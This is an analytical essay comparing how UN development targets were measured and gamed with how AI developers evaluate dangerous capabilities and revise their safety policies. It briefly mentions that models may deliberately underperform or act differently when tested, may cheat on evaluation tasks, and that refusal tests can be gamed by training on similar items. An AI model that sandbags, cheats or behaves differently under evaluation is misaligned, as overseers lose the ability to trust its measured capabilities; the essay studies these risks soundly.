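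The closest proxy so far is a trial in a real laboratory by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters off. Both groups first received four hours of training in using such models.

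Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The organisers gave them goals and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

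Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2 per cent), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the AI group. Its members did better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of them succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

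The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect from those models and weak evidence against a moderate one. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and lab results. The benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps a novice, because a novice cannot tell when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Or the participants may have used the models less effectively than a skilled user would. Four in ten never uploaded a picture to a model. However, people who used the models more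 did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not close the gap.

The trial also left out parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Its results are also dated, because the sessions ended in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. An eight-week trial also could not have informed OpenAI's decision on Astra, which took less than four weeks. In biology, as with water, the most direct measure is the slowest and most expensive, and slowness is a much bigger problem when the thing being measured changes every few months.

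### Tests that are too easy, and tests that find too little

A test is saturated when models score so close to full marks that it no longer separates them. METR's best-known measure shows how this happens. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its testers give models a set of tasks, mostly in software, that human experts have also done, and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

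1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a time horizon of two hours is thus one that should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours.

To find *h*, testers need tasks that the model fails. Most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Once a model could do nearly all of them, there were few failures to fit the curve to, and the estimate depended on a guess about the model's performance on tasks longer than almost any in the set. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

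METR extended the tests in November, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the leading models' new time horizon at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, testers who double the length of their longest tasks gain less than four months before they have to do it again. Longer tasks also cost more to calibrate, because testers have to pay several experts to spend a week or a month on each, unless they rely on an estimate of how long the experts would take.

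The scale is uneven even within its working range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them half an hour. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who sets a threshold should consider where on the scale it falls.

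On the open-ended tasks in the November update, however, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found little or no use in the evaluations that models designed for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of general capability. Training and automated testing both work best where a computer can check the answer, so the abilities that are easiest to measure are also the ones that developers improve fastest. A high score on such tests may overstate what a model can do in a job or a laboratory where the work isn't checked automatically.

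Under-elicitation is the opposite problem, in which testers fail to draw out an ability that the model has. METR tries to prevent it by first working with each model on a small practice set, where staff fix failures unrelated to ability and choose the software that lets the model use tools. They then run the main test six times per task, and afterwards check whether the model had enough computing budget and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Because models may also behave differently when tested, METR checked whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose and judged this unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

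Saturation and under-elicitation can make each other worse. When a model gets full marks on an easy test, the developer can no longer use that test to show that the model is below a threshold, and has to move to harder, less structured ones. Models still do badly on these tests, and testers have the least experience of getting a model's best performance on them. Some developers then fall back on opinion, as Anthropic did when it surveyed its own staff about automated research.

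### What a wrong reading costs

The water indicator made progress look better than it was, and money probably went to new boreholes when it would have done more good spent on chlorine. That was a serious waste, and some people fell ill because of it. But most families with an improved source were better off than before, the contaminated wells could still be treated once someone tested them, and the UN could change the indicator in 2015 and carry on.

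An evaluation informs a yes-or-no decision about safeguards. If it wrongly puts a model below the threshold, the developer may release the model without the filters and access limits that its own framework requires, and later statistics may not reveal the mistake before somebody misuses the model. The developer can add safeguards afterwards if it still runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download.

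The opposite error also does harm. When a filter refuses a biologist's legitimate questions, the biologist loses time and the company loses a customer. AI developers have still tended to accept this error in the hardest cases, by applying safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Development reporting has no real counterpart to this rule. If a country had no data on its water, it went without a figure or received an estimate, but the missing data did not automatically lead anyone to build a pump or treatment plant.

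The laboratory trial's result would lead to different decisions under different rules. A developer that read "no significant difference" as proof that its model was below the threshold would be relying on a test that usually misses a doubling of the odds. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the same result would keep the safeguards on, because the estimates still allow for success rates up to 2.6 times as high. The developer would then have to argue openly that an increase of that size is not "significant", a word the frameworks leave undefined.

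The five-country water survey suggests a partial remedy. It was too small to replace the cheap indicator, but it showed how far off the indicator was, and in which direction. Laboratory trials can do the same for knowledge tests if someone repeats them often enough. A trial with the models of mid-2025 is little guide to those of late 2026, while bacteria tests on a well in 2005 were still a fair guide to the same kind of well in 2010. Developers that want to keep using quick tests for quick decisions will therefore need to run slow trials regularly and allow a margin for how much models have improved since the last one.

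## How have reported results been made to look better?

WHO and UNICEF overstated access to safe water because they had no better measure, and they warned readers about it. Figures are even less reliable when the people reporting them have something to gain. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

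If nobody pays for recorded vaccinations, their number rises mainly when nurses vaccinate more children. If a donor offers a health ministry $20 for each extra child on record, the ministry can earn the money by vaccinating a child or by adding a false record. A false record costs almost nothing, so the ministry can expect to profit from one whenever the chance of discovery times the penalty is less than $20.

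Besides inventing data, officials can change the definition or the baseline, or shift effort towards whatever counts for the target and away from what doesn't. Each kind of gaming needs a different check. A household survey can expose invented data but not a changed definition, because the data may be accurate. Measuring the effect of a new definition requires recalculating the result under the old one. When officials shift effort, both the data and the definition may be sound, and the damage appears only in things that nobody measures.

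### Vaccinations and school enrolment

In 2000 Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines, offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP3). It calculated the payments from the governments' own records.

Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, looked for the effect of these payments in 41 African countries. They compared official coverage with 91 household surveys, in which interviewers ask families which vaccines their children have had. Official figures can be too high for reasons unrelated to Gavi, so Sandefur and Glassman also compared the years before and after 2000, and compared DTP3 with the measles vaccine, for which Gavi paid no such reward.

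Official DTP3 vaccination coverage was 13 per cent higher after 2000 than before. It had risen 4.6 per cent more than coverage in the surveys. About half of that excess was specific to DTP3, and the rest also appeared in measles coverage. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, which summarises the same research, puts the resulting overestimate of coverage at 5 per cent.

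Gavi paid governments only for increases in vaccination coverage, so a modest error in coverage could cause a large error in payments. IHME, a health statistics institute at the University of Washington, calculated in 2008 that governments in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while surveys showed 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million but should have paid $150 million according to the survey figures. Gavi disputed this, and together with WHO identified only eight countries that it might have overpaid, by $30 million to $40 million in total. Most of that was for a single country, which had so far received only half the money. But Gavi used coverage estimates from WHO and UNICEF, which rely partly on governments' reports, so its check was less independent than IHME's.

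How much of the inflation the payments caused is less certain. In more recent surveys, official coverage exceeds survey coverage by about as much for other vaccines as for DTP3, whether or not a country qualifies for Gavi's support. Clinics may overcount for ordinary reasons, such as poor records or outdated population figures. Sandefur and Glassman's comparison over time is still the better test of the payments, because data from a single point in time cannot show whether the discrepancy grew when the payments began.

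For school enrolment, Sandefur and Glassman used 46 surveys from 21 African countries. Fourteen of the countries had at least two surveys, which allowed 21 comparisons of changes over time. Between surveys, enrolment rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points in official figures and 9.8 points in the surveys. Outside Africa, enrolment rose slightly less in official figures than in surveys.

The gap between official and surveyed enrolment grew when governments abolished school fees. Central governments replaced the fees parents had been paying with a grant for each pupil, so a head teacher could bring in money by adding names to the register. Official enrolment had been rising about 2.4 points more than surveyed enrolment, and this difference grew by roughly 10 points after the reform. In Rwanda, the official rate rose from 81.9 to 98.7 per cent between 2005 and 2010, while the surveyed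 rate rose from 85.4 to 87.3 per cent.

The changes in official and surveyed enrolment rates differed most in Kenya. Between 1998 and 2003, the official rate rose by 17.8 points, while the surveyed rate fell by 3.6. However, the official rate started far below the surveyed one and was still below it in 2003, so some of the rise may have come from schools registering real pupils whom they had previously left out.

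Sandefur and Glassman conclude that governments misled a donor about vaccinations and that schools misled governments about enrolment. A ministry that relies on schools' figures can therefore publish an inflated enrolment total in good faith. The leaders of an AI company are in a similar position if they rely on test results from staff who want to release the model.

Official figures can also make a government's results look better than they are even when nobody has manipulated them. Tanzania's official price index rose by 5.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, but prices in household surveys rose by 9.8 per cent. Dollar-a-day poverty fell by 16.7 percentage points when measured with the official index, but by only 3.2 points when Sandefur and Glassman used the survey prices. Statisticians typically collect official prices in markets, mostly in cities, and that alone could explain the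 difference.

### How "halving" came to mean a cut of 27 per cent

Suppose a country has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are poor. By the deadline, its population has grown to 1,400 and its poverty rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per cent, which meets a target of halving the rate. But 140 people are still poor, so the number of poor people has fallen by only 30 per cent. To halve the number, the country would have had to reduce it to 100, or about 7 per cent of its population. In general, if the population grows by a factor *g*, the rate halves when the number of poor people falls by a fraction 1 − *g*/2. If the population doubles, the rate halves even if the number of poor people stays the same.

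The philosopher Thomas Pogge has argued that governments used this arithmetic to weaken their promises. At the World Food Summit in Rome in 1996, they pledged to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, they pledged to halve the proportion of the world's people who were hungry or extremely poor. The UN then tracked the proportion of people in developing countries, whose populations grow faster, and counted from 1990. Pogge, in *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise*, applied all three versions to the World Bank's count of people in extreme poverty:

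| | Rome, 1996 | Millennium Declaration, 2000 | MDG as the UN tracked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments would halve | Number of people | Share of the world's people | Share of people in developing countries |
| Baseline year | 1996 | 2000 | 1990 |
| Poor people in the baseline year | 1,656 million | 1,665 million | 1,813 million |
| Most allowed in 2015 | 828 million | 993 million | 1,324 million |
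| Required fall in the number | 50% | 40% | 27% |

Moving the baseline from 2000 to 1990 weakened the poverty target the most. In the lecture *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, Pogge (2003) calculated the effect of each change, using the poverty counts then available. Halving the number of poor people from its 2000 level would have allowed 585 million in 2015. Halving the proportion of poor people instead raised this to 694 million, moving the baseline to 1990 raised it to 883 million, and leaving out rich countries raised it to 937 million. The 1990 baseline also let governments count progress made before they adopted the goals. According to the UN, East Asia and the Pacific had already met the poverty target in 1999.

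Using proportions is easy to defend. In the invented country, 280 people would be poor if the rate had stayed at 20 per cent, so halving the rate spared 140 people from poverty. Pogge objects to governments keeping the word "halve" while lowering what it required, not to proportions as such. But his account simplifies the history. The donors' list of May 1996, six months before the Rome summit, already referred to the proportion of people in developing countries. In addition, the Rome pledge was about hunger, and Pogge himself extended it to income poverty.

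*The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals* (McArthur, 2016) gives the officials' reasons for choosing 1990. Many countries had no data for 2000 and would not for several years, so an earlier baseline let monitoring start at once. The officials also thought that 1990 fitted historical trends better and would ease the pressure on world leaders, since they wanted goals that governments could achieve. This supports part of Pogge's case. McArthur acknowledges that a 1990 baseline does not fit governments' promise to cut child and maternal mortality from "their current rates".

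There is also a technical argument for starting in 1990. According to Vandemoortele in *The MDGs*, the drafters based their percentages on 25 years of past trends, so starting in 2000 would have meant asking for 25 years of progress in 15.

The weaker target mattered less for poverty than Pogge feared. The UN's final count put the number of extremely poor people in 2015 at 836 million, below the 1,324 million that the MDG allowed and close to the 828 million he had derived from the Rome pledge. Pogge would not accept this as proof of success. He considers the World Bank's poverty counts worthless, partly because he thinks its poverty line is too low. By the Bank's own figures, the number of people below the line fell by 0.7 per cent between 1987 and 1998, but the number living on less than twice that amount rose by 10.3 per cent.

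### The hunger figures of 2012

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the UN (FAO) revised its hunger estimates three years before the deadline. FAO estimates how much food a country has per person and how unevenly people share it, then calculates from these figures how many get too few calories. After the food price rises of 2007 and 2008, it reported that more than a billion people were hungry in 2009 (*How We Count Hunger Matters*, 2013).

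In 2012 FAO recalculated its whole series of undernourishment estimates back to 1990. *The State of Food Insecurity in the World 2012* reported that the number of undernourished people in developing countries had fallen from 980 million in 1990–92 to 852 million in 2010–12, and that the MDG target was "within reach". The previous year's edition had reported a rise from 833 million in 1990–92 to 856 million in 2008–10.

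In a technical note, FAO (2012) published the effect of each revision. Subtracting the effect on the recent figure from the effect on the baseline shows how much each one improved the trend:

| Revision | Effect on 1990–92 (millions) | Effect on 2008–10 (millions) | Improvement in the trend (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | +24 | −11 | 35 |
| People's heights | −21 | −26 | 5 |
| Food supply | +12 | −60 | 72 |
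| Food lost in retail | +112 | +125 | −13 |
| Statistical method | +20 | −32 | 52 |
| Total | +147 | −4 | 151 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from new data on population, height and food supply, which any statistical agency would eventually have had to use. The new statistical method contributed about a third. The biggest revision, for food lost in shops and markets, made the trend slightly worse. The exact split depends on the order in which FAO applied the changes. Still, the changes do not look chosen to make governments look good. FAO had also acted on a request from the Committee on World Food Security, a body in which governments take part, and had discussed the method with outside experts in 2011.

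A separate problem with the figure of a billion was that it came from a forecast, and FAO had already stopped using such forecasts in 2011. FAO statistician Carlo Cafiero explained in *UN stands firm in face of hunger stats accusation* (2015) that the old model wrongly assumed everybody faced international food prices, when some governments had shielded their people by stopping food exports. FAO statistics director Pietro Gennari called the figure "in a way a mistake, an error", according to *UN Lowers Estimate Of World’s Hungry*.

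Pogge (2015), in *World hunger books are cooked*, called it bad practice to change a method so drastically in year 22 of a 25-year exercise, and did not find it credible that hunger had kept falling while food prices nearly doubled. FAO admits that its indicator does not fully capture the effect of price spikes, so the smooth decline it shows is weak evidence that hunger kept falling as prices rose.

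Pogge also criticizes the definition of hunger. FAO counts people as undernourished only if they go for more than a year without enough calories for a sedentary life. Pogge argues that a rickshaw driver, who burns 3,000 to 4,000 kilocalories a day, would die before he met that definition. This is a strong objection to the level of FAO's figures, but it doesn't explain the change in 2012, because the older estimates used the same calorie minimum.

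Even with the new method, developing countries missed the target. FAO estimated in 2015 that 12.9 per cent of their people were undernourished, against a target of 11.7 per cent. Under the Rome pledge, they would have missed by far more. Pogge calculated that the number of hungry people in the world had fallen by less than 15 per cent since 1996.

### Moving effort to what counts

A government can also meet a target with accurate data and a fixed definition by helping the people who are easiest to move past the threshold. Suppose 100 people live 10 cents a day below the poverty line, and another 100 live 60 cents below it. With $10 a day, a government can lift everyone in the first group over the line, or 16 people in the second. A target for the poverty rate favours the first choice, although the second group is much poorer. The people who receive the money are better off, so calling this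 gaming may be unfair, but the fall in the reported rate overstates the gains of the poorest.

Donors can do the same with whole countries. Vandemoortele objected to proposals to distribute aid and debt relief according to countries' performance on the MDGs. Malaysia would then have received more than Malawi, which is landlocked and has poor soil and high rates of malaria and HIV.

An AI developer measures its safeguards partly by how often a model refuses forbidden requests. If it trains the model on requests very similar to those in the test, the refusal rate will rise, but the model may still answer forbidden requests that are worded differently. As with the development targets, the developer wants a good result, so it has reason to focus on improvements that the test will measure.

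### Why AI developers gain from a low reading

A developer that reports crossing a dangerous-capability threshold has to pay for stronger security, refuse some customers and perhaps delay a release. Goodhart's law therefore predicts that developers will understate what their models can do on the tests that trigger safeguards, although they still have the usual reason to overstate it on the benchmarks they advertise.

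A developer can get a low score on a dangerous-capability test without lying, whereas inflating vaccination figures requires someone to record a child who was never vaccinated. The score can be low simply because testers didn't try hard enough to draw out what the model can do, which is called under-elicitation. They may not even be aware of it, particularly if a company has its best engineers working on coding benchmarks and gives a small team two weeks to test for weapons knowledge.

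According to GovAI, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk.

GovAI finds another bad incentive in the policy's escape clause. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent protection. If Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and relied on this clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the total risk, even if it added a lot.

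Developers have sometimes reported unwelcome results despite the incentive to make results look better, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. These cases are weaker evidence of what a company would do if the result meant a long delay, since Anthropic launched Opus 4 with the safeguards in place and OpenAI released Astra two days after its finding.

The incentive also matters more as testing relies more on judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. It acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it redefined the threshold. To its credit, it had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for such models whether or not they crossed the threshold,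 so readers got some of the analysis anyway.

The rewritten policy reduces what Anthropic has to do alone when a model crosses a threshold. That should make honest reporting easier, just as a ministry has less reason to report vaccinations that never happened if no donor pays for each vaccinated child. But a donor that stops paying per child also stops rewarding real vaccinations, and a threshold with weaker consequences protects the public less even if the company reports accurately. Sandefur and Glassman's research suggests keeping the consequences but having someone other than the party that bears them do the measuring.

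### Changed rules at AI developers

Anthropic keeps a public log of its policy changes and publishes marked-up versions showing most of them. This makes its changes easier to criticise than those of a more secretive company, and anyone comparing developers should allow for that.

In October 2024, a year after its policy took effect, Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days past the three-month limit. It said the extra days had allowed staff to get better results out of the model. It then extended the limit to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

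The reason for the extension is plausible, because rushed testing produces falsely low scores, the errors that matter most. But a two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay. If the length of tasks models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, as recent estimates suggest, it grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. These figures overstate the effect of the extension, because models were probably improving more slowly in 2024 and the policy also called for new tests after a large increase in training scale.

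Two of the other lapses may have led Anthropic to underestimate its models. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The old policy also required a safety margin, so that a model about six times larger in scale would not cross a threshold before the next test, but in one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track gaps in its testing methods and changed the policy to say that it could not make confident predictions about the margin with its techniques.

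Anthropic made a more questionable change on 14 May 2025. Its security standard for more dangerous models was meant to stop people from stealing them, but it already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened this exception to cover any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

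Anthropic called this a minor revision and referred readers to the policy's changelog. The change may have had a good practical reason, since a company cannot easily protect a model against skilled employees who need access to it for their work. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has emphasised how much effort it took to develop these protections. But Anthropic knew all this when it wrote the narrower exception, or could have found it out before the week of the release. Anthropic also did not say in its public notice whether the protections in place that month would have met the old standard. If they would have, the change made little difference, but if not, Anthropic met its standard partly by rewriting it.

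Anthropic did not explain some of the changes. Its February 2026 policy rewrite removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers and dropped any mention of cyber operations, which the company had been assessing without a formal threshold. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to be catastrophic.

Other developers have also changed which dangers they track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, which reduced the number of results that could trigger safeguards. It said it would address persuasion through usage rules instead, such as a ban on political campaigning. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, so more results could trigger its safeguards. The two categories are not identical, but they are similar enough that evidence about the danger is unlikely to explain both decisions.

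### Telling a revision from gaming

Under a rule against all revisions, the UN would still be measuring access to water by the type of source. AI developers also have to replace tests that become too easy for their models, so outsiders need some way to tell whether a revision improves the measure or only makes the results look better.

When a rule changes, the most useful evidence is the result under the old rule. Readers could see from FAO's table where its improved trend came from, and critics could argue about the details. An AI developer that replaces a test can run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results. When it changes a security standard, it can state whether it met the old one. This takes little work, although it only works if models still score differently on the old test.

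A revision should also go no further than its reason justifies. The lack of data for 2000 justified using 1990 as a temporary baseline, but the UN could have replaced it once the data arrived. Similarly, needing a few more days to test does not justify taking three more months.

Outsiders can count how many of a series of revisions favoured the party that wrote them. If each revision were independent and equally likely to go either way, five in a row would all favour that party about 3 per cent of the time. Anthropic's record is mixed. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, which gave it more to test for, and two months later it loosened the security standard. The count is only a rough guide, because a company can offset one important concession to itself with several trivial restrictions.

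It is easier to regulate when a developer loosens its rules than why it does so. A developer could promise that if it loosens a rule, the change will apply only from the next model onwards, so that it can't weaken a standard just before having to meet it. Under such a promise, Anthropic would have had to protect Opus 4 against more kinds of insiders, delay the release or publicly explain an exception. Stricter rules could still take effect at once.

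None of this would catch a developer that keeps its rules unchanged but tests half-heartedly. Sandefur and Glassman could detect inflated vaccination figures because survey teams had asked families directly. To detect understated capabilities, someone outside the company would have to test the same model, with enough time and access to get its best performance.

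## Did the commitments change behaviour, and which ones were kept?

Even when its figures are accurate, a country may have reached a target for reasons unrelated to the target. China was cutting poverty quickly in the 1990s and would probably have continued without the UN's goals. To find out whether the goals made a difference, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. Every UN member signed up at once, which left no other countries to compare them with, so researchers have had to compare the years after 2000 with the years before.

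### Did progress speed up after 2000?

In *Change of Pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) worked out how fast each developing country was improving before the goals and extended that trend to 2015. Suppose a country had 100 child deaths per thousand births in 2000 and had been cutting the rate by 2 per cent a year. On that trend it would reach 74 by 2015. If it actually cut the rate by 4 per cent a year, it would reach 54, so the faster pace would save about 20 of every thousand children born in 2015. They made this kind of calculation for each country and added up the results.

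*Change of pace* estimates that 21.0 to 29.7 million more people survived than would have if earlier trends had continued. The total is made up of 8.8 to 17.3 million children, 8.7 million people kept alive by HIV treatment, 3.1 million who would otherwise have died of tuberculosis, and about half a million mothers. Roughly two-thirds of the total were in sub-Saharan Africa, and only about a fifth were in China and India. The later journal version has a similar range, 20.9 to 30.3 million.

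The figure for children nearly doubles depending on which years are used as the baseline for the time before the goals. Progress was unusually slow in the early 1990s, so almost any later period compares well with the decade as a whole. McArthur and Rasmussen therefore also used a more cautious baseline, 1996 to 2001.

Outside health, progress often failed to speed up:

| | Did developing countries meet the target? | Difference from the earlier trend |
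|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | No | 8.8 to 17.3 million more children survived |
| Primary schooling | No | 111 million more people finished primary school |
| Extreme poverty | Yes | 471 million fewer poor people (by 2013) |
| Sanitation | No | 19 million more people with access |
| Water, by the official indicator | Yes | 99 million fewer people with access |
| Hunger | No, narrowly | 169 million more undernourished people |

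Whether a target was met is a poor guide to whether progress sped up. The world met the target for access to water five years early without access growing any faster than before, but missed the target for child deaths even though they fell much faster than before.

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, was more sceptical. He looked for the year in which each trend bent. In simplified form, his model is

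log(*y*) = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dS*

where *y* is the indicator and *t* is the year. *D* is 0 before a proposed break and 1 from then on, while *S* is 0 before the break and then counts the years since. The old rate of change is *b*, a sudden jump would show up in *c*, and *d* is the change in pace after the break. Friedman tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the break and kept the one that fitted best. If the best year was 2000 or earlier, he ruled out the goals as the cause, because governments adopted the Millennium Declaration only in September 2000.

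Of the 19 indicators with enough data, about half showed no change of pace and about a third sped up before 2001. Friedman ran the analysis four ways, with and without middle-income countries and with and without countries that had an outsized influence on the result. Only one indicator, the burden of debt payments, improved faster from 2001 onwards in all four versions. The decline in child mortality had already sped up by 2000.

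Friedman then ran the same test on nine indicators that the goals left out, such as crop production and military spending, and nearly all continued at their old pace. So the pace did change for the subjects on the UN's list, but too early for the list to have caused it. He attributes this to the drafters taking many of their targets from campaigns already under way in the 1990s.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. If a country cut child deaths by 2 per cent a year until 1996 and by 4 per cent a year from then on, Friedman would date the break to 1996 and give the goals no credit. The country's progress after 2000 would be faster than its 1990 to 2000 average of 2.8 per cent, but no faster than its rate from 1996 to 2001. Using the more cautious 1996 to 2001 baseline therefore answers much of Friedman's objection, and McArthur and Rasmussen still find 8.8 million extra surviving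 children when they use it. That suggests the pace picked up again after 2001, which Friedman's model could easily miss because it allows each indicator only one break.

The choice of indicators also matters. Friedman lacked the data to test maternal mortality, hunger or school completion. For HIV, he used the share of people living with the virus and found a turning point in 1997, years before large treatment programmes began. But treatment can raise that share by keeping people alive. McArthur and Rasmussen counted deaths instead.

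Neither study shows that the goals caused anything. McArthur and Rasmussen say they did not test for causality, and they disclose that McArthur managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised the Secretary-General on the goals. Friedman allows that the goals may have sustained earlier gains or prevented a slowdown. *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, an article for the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, reaches a similar conclusion. Its author reasoned that if the goals worked as intended, health spending, immunisation and access to water should have risen and reduced child mortality. Child deaths did fall faster after 2000, but across 129 countries the author could not attribute the change to the goals.

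The goals most plausibly helped where they had money and an institution behind them. Health had both. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, made its first grants in 2003, and the United States launched a large AIDS programme the same year. Sanitation and hunger had no comparable backers, and progress on them accelerated much less. Economic growth alone is a weak explanation, because it would have had to speed up school completion and HIV treatment without speeding up progress on water. Nobody knows whether donors would have paid for AIDS treatment without the goals.

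### What governments did with the SDGs

The SDGs still have four years to run, but *The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force?* (Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit, 2022) already brings together the work of 61 scholars who reviewed more than 3,000 studies. The clearest effects they found were on language. Ministries cite the goals in policy documents, cities in their communications and companies in annual reports. Some governments created units to carry out the goals, but many of these copied existing structures or had little power.

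The reviewers found hardly any sign that governments, apart from some local authorities, had moved significant amounts of money. Changes in law were also rare. Governments tended to pick the goals they already favoured. Paraguay, for example, adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs existed and never merged the two.

The review is limited to what the underlying studies examined, and few of them could trace a reform to a single cause. It may have found "little evidence" of new laws partly because it is hard to show that a UN resolution led to a law. The finding on budgets is stronger, because governments publish their spending and a large shift would have been hard to miss.

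Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*, looked more closely at which goals governments choose, using the voluntary national reviews of 19 countries at different income levels. Governments of both rich and poor countries gave much more priority to ending poverty (the first goal) and to economic growth (the eighth) than to the others (summarised in GLOBALGOALS, *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs*, 2020). In Bhutan and Vietnam, which the paper covers in more depth, the chosen goals matched objectives that national leaders had set long before 2015.

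Governments write their own national reviews for an audience at the UN, so the reviews are better evidence of what governments want to be seen doing than of what they do. Still, a government that wanted to hide that it favoured some goals could have claimed to treat all 17 equally, as the agreement requires.

*Country-specific progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals* (Xing, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison of results rather than priorities. It compares the average yearly change in 117 indicators across 167 countries before and after 2015. About 44 per cent of the country-indicator combinations did better after 2015, and about 43 per cent did worse. If the goals had a general effect on the pace of progress, other forces offset it.

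Progress more often sped up on indicators that started with low scores and more often slowed down on those that started with high scores. Vaccination rates in countries that had already been doing well were among the worst performers. This is partly because a country that vaccinates 88 per cent of its children has less room to improve than one that vaccinates 40 per cent. The pandemic worsened results at both ends of the scale, but it cannot explain why progress was so uneven before 2020.

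Child mortality, where the case that the MDGs sped up progress is strongest, also improved more slowly under the longer list of SDGs. According to Brookings' *How is the world doing on the SDGs?*, deaths of young children fell from 6.1 million in 2015 to 4.9 million in 2022, but progress slowed significantly in 42 low- and middle-income countries and sped up in only 20.

### What companies did with their White House promises

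Nobody can run Friedman's test on AI companies. There are too few of them, they made their promises when the technology was new, and no one had measured their safety practices for ten years beforehand. Researchers have mostly checked whether companies kept their promises, without knowing what the companies would have done without them.

The most careful check covers promises made before the Seoul summit. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the White House's own words. One indicator, under the commitment to protect model weights, is whether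 a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model.

A company got a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

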